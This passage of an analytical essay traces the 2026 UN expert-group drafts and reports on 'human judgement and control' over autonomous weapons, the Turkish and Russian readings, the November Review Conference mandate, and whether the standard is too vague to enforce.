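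The chair circulated a draft of the group's final report on 7 July 2026, with the control measures in paragraph 36. The phrase was now just "human judgement and control", and a separate explanation replaced the earlier adjective about context. As Just Security describes the text on the table when the last session opened, the requirement did not imply constant direct human control, and states should consider factors such as the operational setting and the weapon's capabilities when deciding how much control was appropriate. This was clearer than the adjective because it ruled out a requirement that someone always steer the weapon, but it left open whether someone must always be able to stop it.

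Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement that Bonnie Docherty delivered on 1 September, lists the contents of paragraph 36. The paragraph still included the chain of command, the limits on each operation, the requirement that only humans change targets and mission parameters, and the means of deactivation. The restriction to military objects, the measure that best excluded the rifle hunter, had been removed, which the ICRC regretted.

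The July draft was stronger than the December draft in one respect. Its paragraph 39(c), to which the ICRC drew attention, required the functioning of the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The December draft had only required states to make sure that the right people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and expected effects. A force can often learn these by testing a weapon many times, even if it cannot explain any single decision the weapon makes. Explainability would have been the harder requirement to meet for a learned system such as the rifle hunter.

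### What the group adopted in September

The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, though the official date was 4 September because the chair had announced that he would stop the official clock. Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's affirmation that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but called the text significantly watered down.

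| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Draft of July 2026 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Needed, if "context-appropriate" | Required, with factors for deciding how much | Still required for compliance with the law |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Included | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not listed | Required | Removed |
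| Design and development | Included | Included | Removed |
| Body of law | International law, especially humanitarian law | International law, especially humanitarian law | Humanitarian law |

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Neither account links any deletion to a particular government.

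The reference to ethics had been weak, since an officer can give "due regard" to ethical considerations and attack anyway. But it was the only reason other than legal compliance in the December measures on control. Without it, the report's only argument for human control is that people need it to ensure their weapons are used in line with humanitarian law. That argument does not support the objections of Asaro and Leveringhaus, which would apply even if a weapon's use were always lawful.

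Opponents can still appeal to the Martens clause, an old provision that the December draft repeated from the treaty's preamble. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause places civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Sparrow's argument from convention would fit under this clause, though the survey evidence for his argument is thin.

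The removal of predictability and explainability affects control more directly, because Roff and Moyes list predictable, reliable and transparent technology first among their four elements. In den Bosch told a meeting of the treaty's parties the following week that the measures to reduce risk still rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances. That requirement would probably be enough for the radar hunter, but a force using a learned system might argue that extensive test results give it all the understanding it needs.

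The order of the words may matter. On 1 September Docherty asked the group to attach "human" to both "judgement" and "control". In the automatic transcripts, both the Turkish delegate, on 4 September, and in den Bosch, a week later, say "control and human judgement". If "human" applies only to judgement, a government could argue that software may do some of the controlling. The United States had objected to the term "human control", so such a change would have made it easier for the Americans to agree.

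### How Türkiye and Russia read the words

Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye said it would join the consensus on certain understandings. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement do not establish new legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law or require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also understood the rule about mission parameters to allow a weapon to perform autonomous functions, including protecting itself and navigating, within parameters that a human has authorised beforehand.

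On this reading, the macro-choice is enough in many cases. Once a commander has authorised a profile, an area and a time, the weapon can act within them without further human judgement, as long as the attack complies with existing law. The Turkish delegate added that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument. His government could accept the words about control because it understood them to change none of its obligations.

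Russia gave its reading at the preparatory meeting the following week. According to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with humanitarian law. He then said that the specific forms and methods of control should be left to states, and that Russia saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions or prohibitions. His endorsement of human control was warmer than a Russian diplomat's remarks to the United Nations in May 2023. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the diplomat said many delegations gave priority to human control but Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

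The Russian reading also requires nothing of Russia. The operators who directed a drone towards the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and left software to choose the specific target, could count as exercising human control if Russia decided that this form was enough. Under both the Turkish and Russian readings, other states can judge the attack by humanitarian law, which exists independently of any state's policy, but the Russian reading gives them no standard for judging the control itself.

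### The mandate of November

By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the treaty, a majority of about 55 per cent of its 128 parties. A little over 40 states had backed negotiations when the March session opened. In October the First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and decides by vote, passed a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. According to Anews, the Red Cross said 163 states supported that call.

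The treaty's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The conference did not accept the proposal, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

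The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the conference's president, said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed on "develop" (the English reports also use "elaborate"). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

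The new mandate is a small advance. From 2024 to 2026 the group only had to formulate "elements of an instrument", and now it is supposed to produce the instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the outstanding issues, which include human control.

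Under the treaty, the parties must convene a conference to negotiate a new protocol if a majority agrees, and Just Security's writer thought in August that a majority probably already agreed. States could also move the talks to the General Assembly or to a separate process that does not need consensus. Either might produce a stricter definition of control, but the states with the most advanced weapons could decline to accept it. The same writer worries that NATO members might be bound by different rules while fighting together.

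### Whether the phrase is too vague to enforce

Critics can reasonably ask whether "meaningful human control" is specific enough to be law, even after a decade of drafting. The international lawyer Masoud Zamani argues in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that it does not yet provide a clear and enforceable standard. He examines the elements that states listed for a 2024 report by the Secretary-General. One is that people must be able to exercise judgement "to the extent required by international humanitarian law", which leaves unclear whether existing rules settle the extent or states would have to write new ones. Another is the ability to interrupt the weapon, although some munitions cannot be called back once activated. Zamani would use the concept to guide legal reviews and design standards, and doubts that commanders could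 apply it in battle.

Eklund's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* similarly concludes that nobody has defined the concept well enough to base regulation on it. The main participants disagree about whether a weapon may select and engage targets autonomously at all, and whether an operator must always be able to cancel an engagement.

Defenders of the phrase "meaningful human control" can point out that much of the law of war also leaves hard cases to judgement. Under the proportionality rule, for example, two careful officers can disagree about whether to attack a radar beside a clinic. Few people conclude that states should abolish the rule, since on any reading it forbids knowingly killing a hundred civilians to destroy one lorry.

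The comparison helps, but the two disagreements differ in kind. Officers who disagree about the clinic at least agree that they must compare expected harm to civilians with the military advantage, whereas governments that disagree about control have not settled what to assess. One government may ask whether the commander understood the weapon, another whether she could recall it, and a third whether she approved the particular target. The radar hunter over the empty desert meets the first of these tests but not the other two.

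The measures in paragraph 36 reduce this difficulty. Under them, an investigator would look at the types of target, the duration, the area, the number of engagements and the means of deactivation. A force that sends a weapon with a broad target profile over a populated province for a month, with no way to switch it off, has clearly failed to keep control, even if nobody can say exactly where the line is. The phrase is then about as usable as proportionality, provided that someone other than the weapon's user can apply it. An officer cannot make an attack proportionate by declaring it so, because lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded. Russia's reading would let each state decide what counts as control, and a standard this imprecise cannot be enforced against a state that interprets it for itself.

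The other defence is that vagueness made agreement possible. The phrase did start the conversation among states that Moyes had intended. In September, 128 countries accepted a text on weapons that some of them are already building and using, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A precise text would probably have lost the support of Russia, the United States or Türkiye.

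The history of the drafts supports this defence only in part. "Meaningful human control" is as vague as any of the alternatives, yet it never won consensus. The United States objected to "control" as well as to "meaningful". According to Just Security, the group had agreed before its last session on fairly specific measures, such as self-destruct mechanisms and limits on the number of engagements and types of target, while it was still arguing about the general principle. States probably accepted these measures because they were not binding, and they seem to have been more wary of vague wording that might acquire legal force. Türkiye made a similar point about the whole text, calling the qualifiers in the report's recommendations essential to its consent.

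The agreement therefore matters less than the number of countries suggests. A later Lieber Institute post, *How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons*, argues that the final report does little more than restate existing law. Still, the specific measures give the negotiators of 2027 and 2028 something more concrete to debate than which adjective should describe human control. They could ask whether an operator must be able to cancel an attack after launch, and for which targets. States would disagree about the answer, as Eklund observes, but if a rule specified one, a weapon's design could be checked against it.
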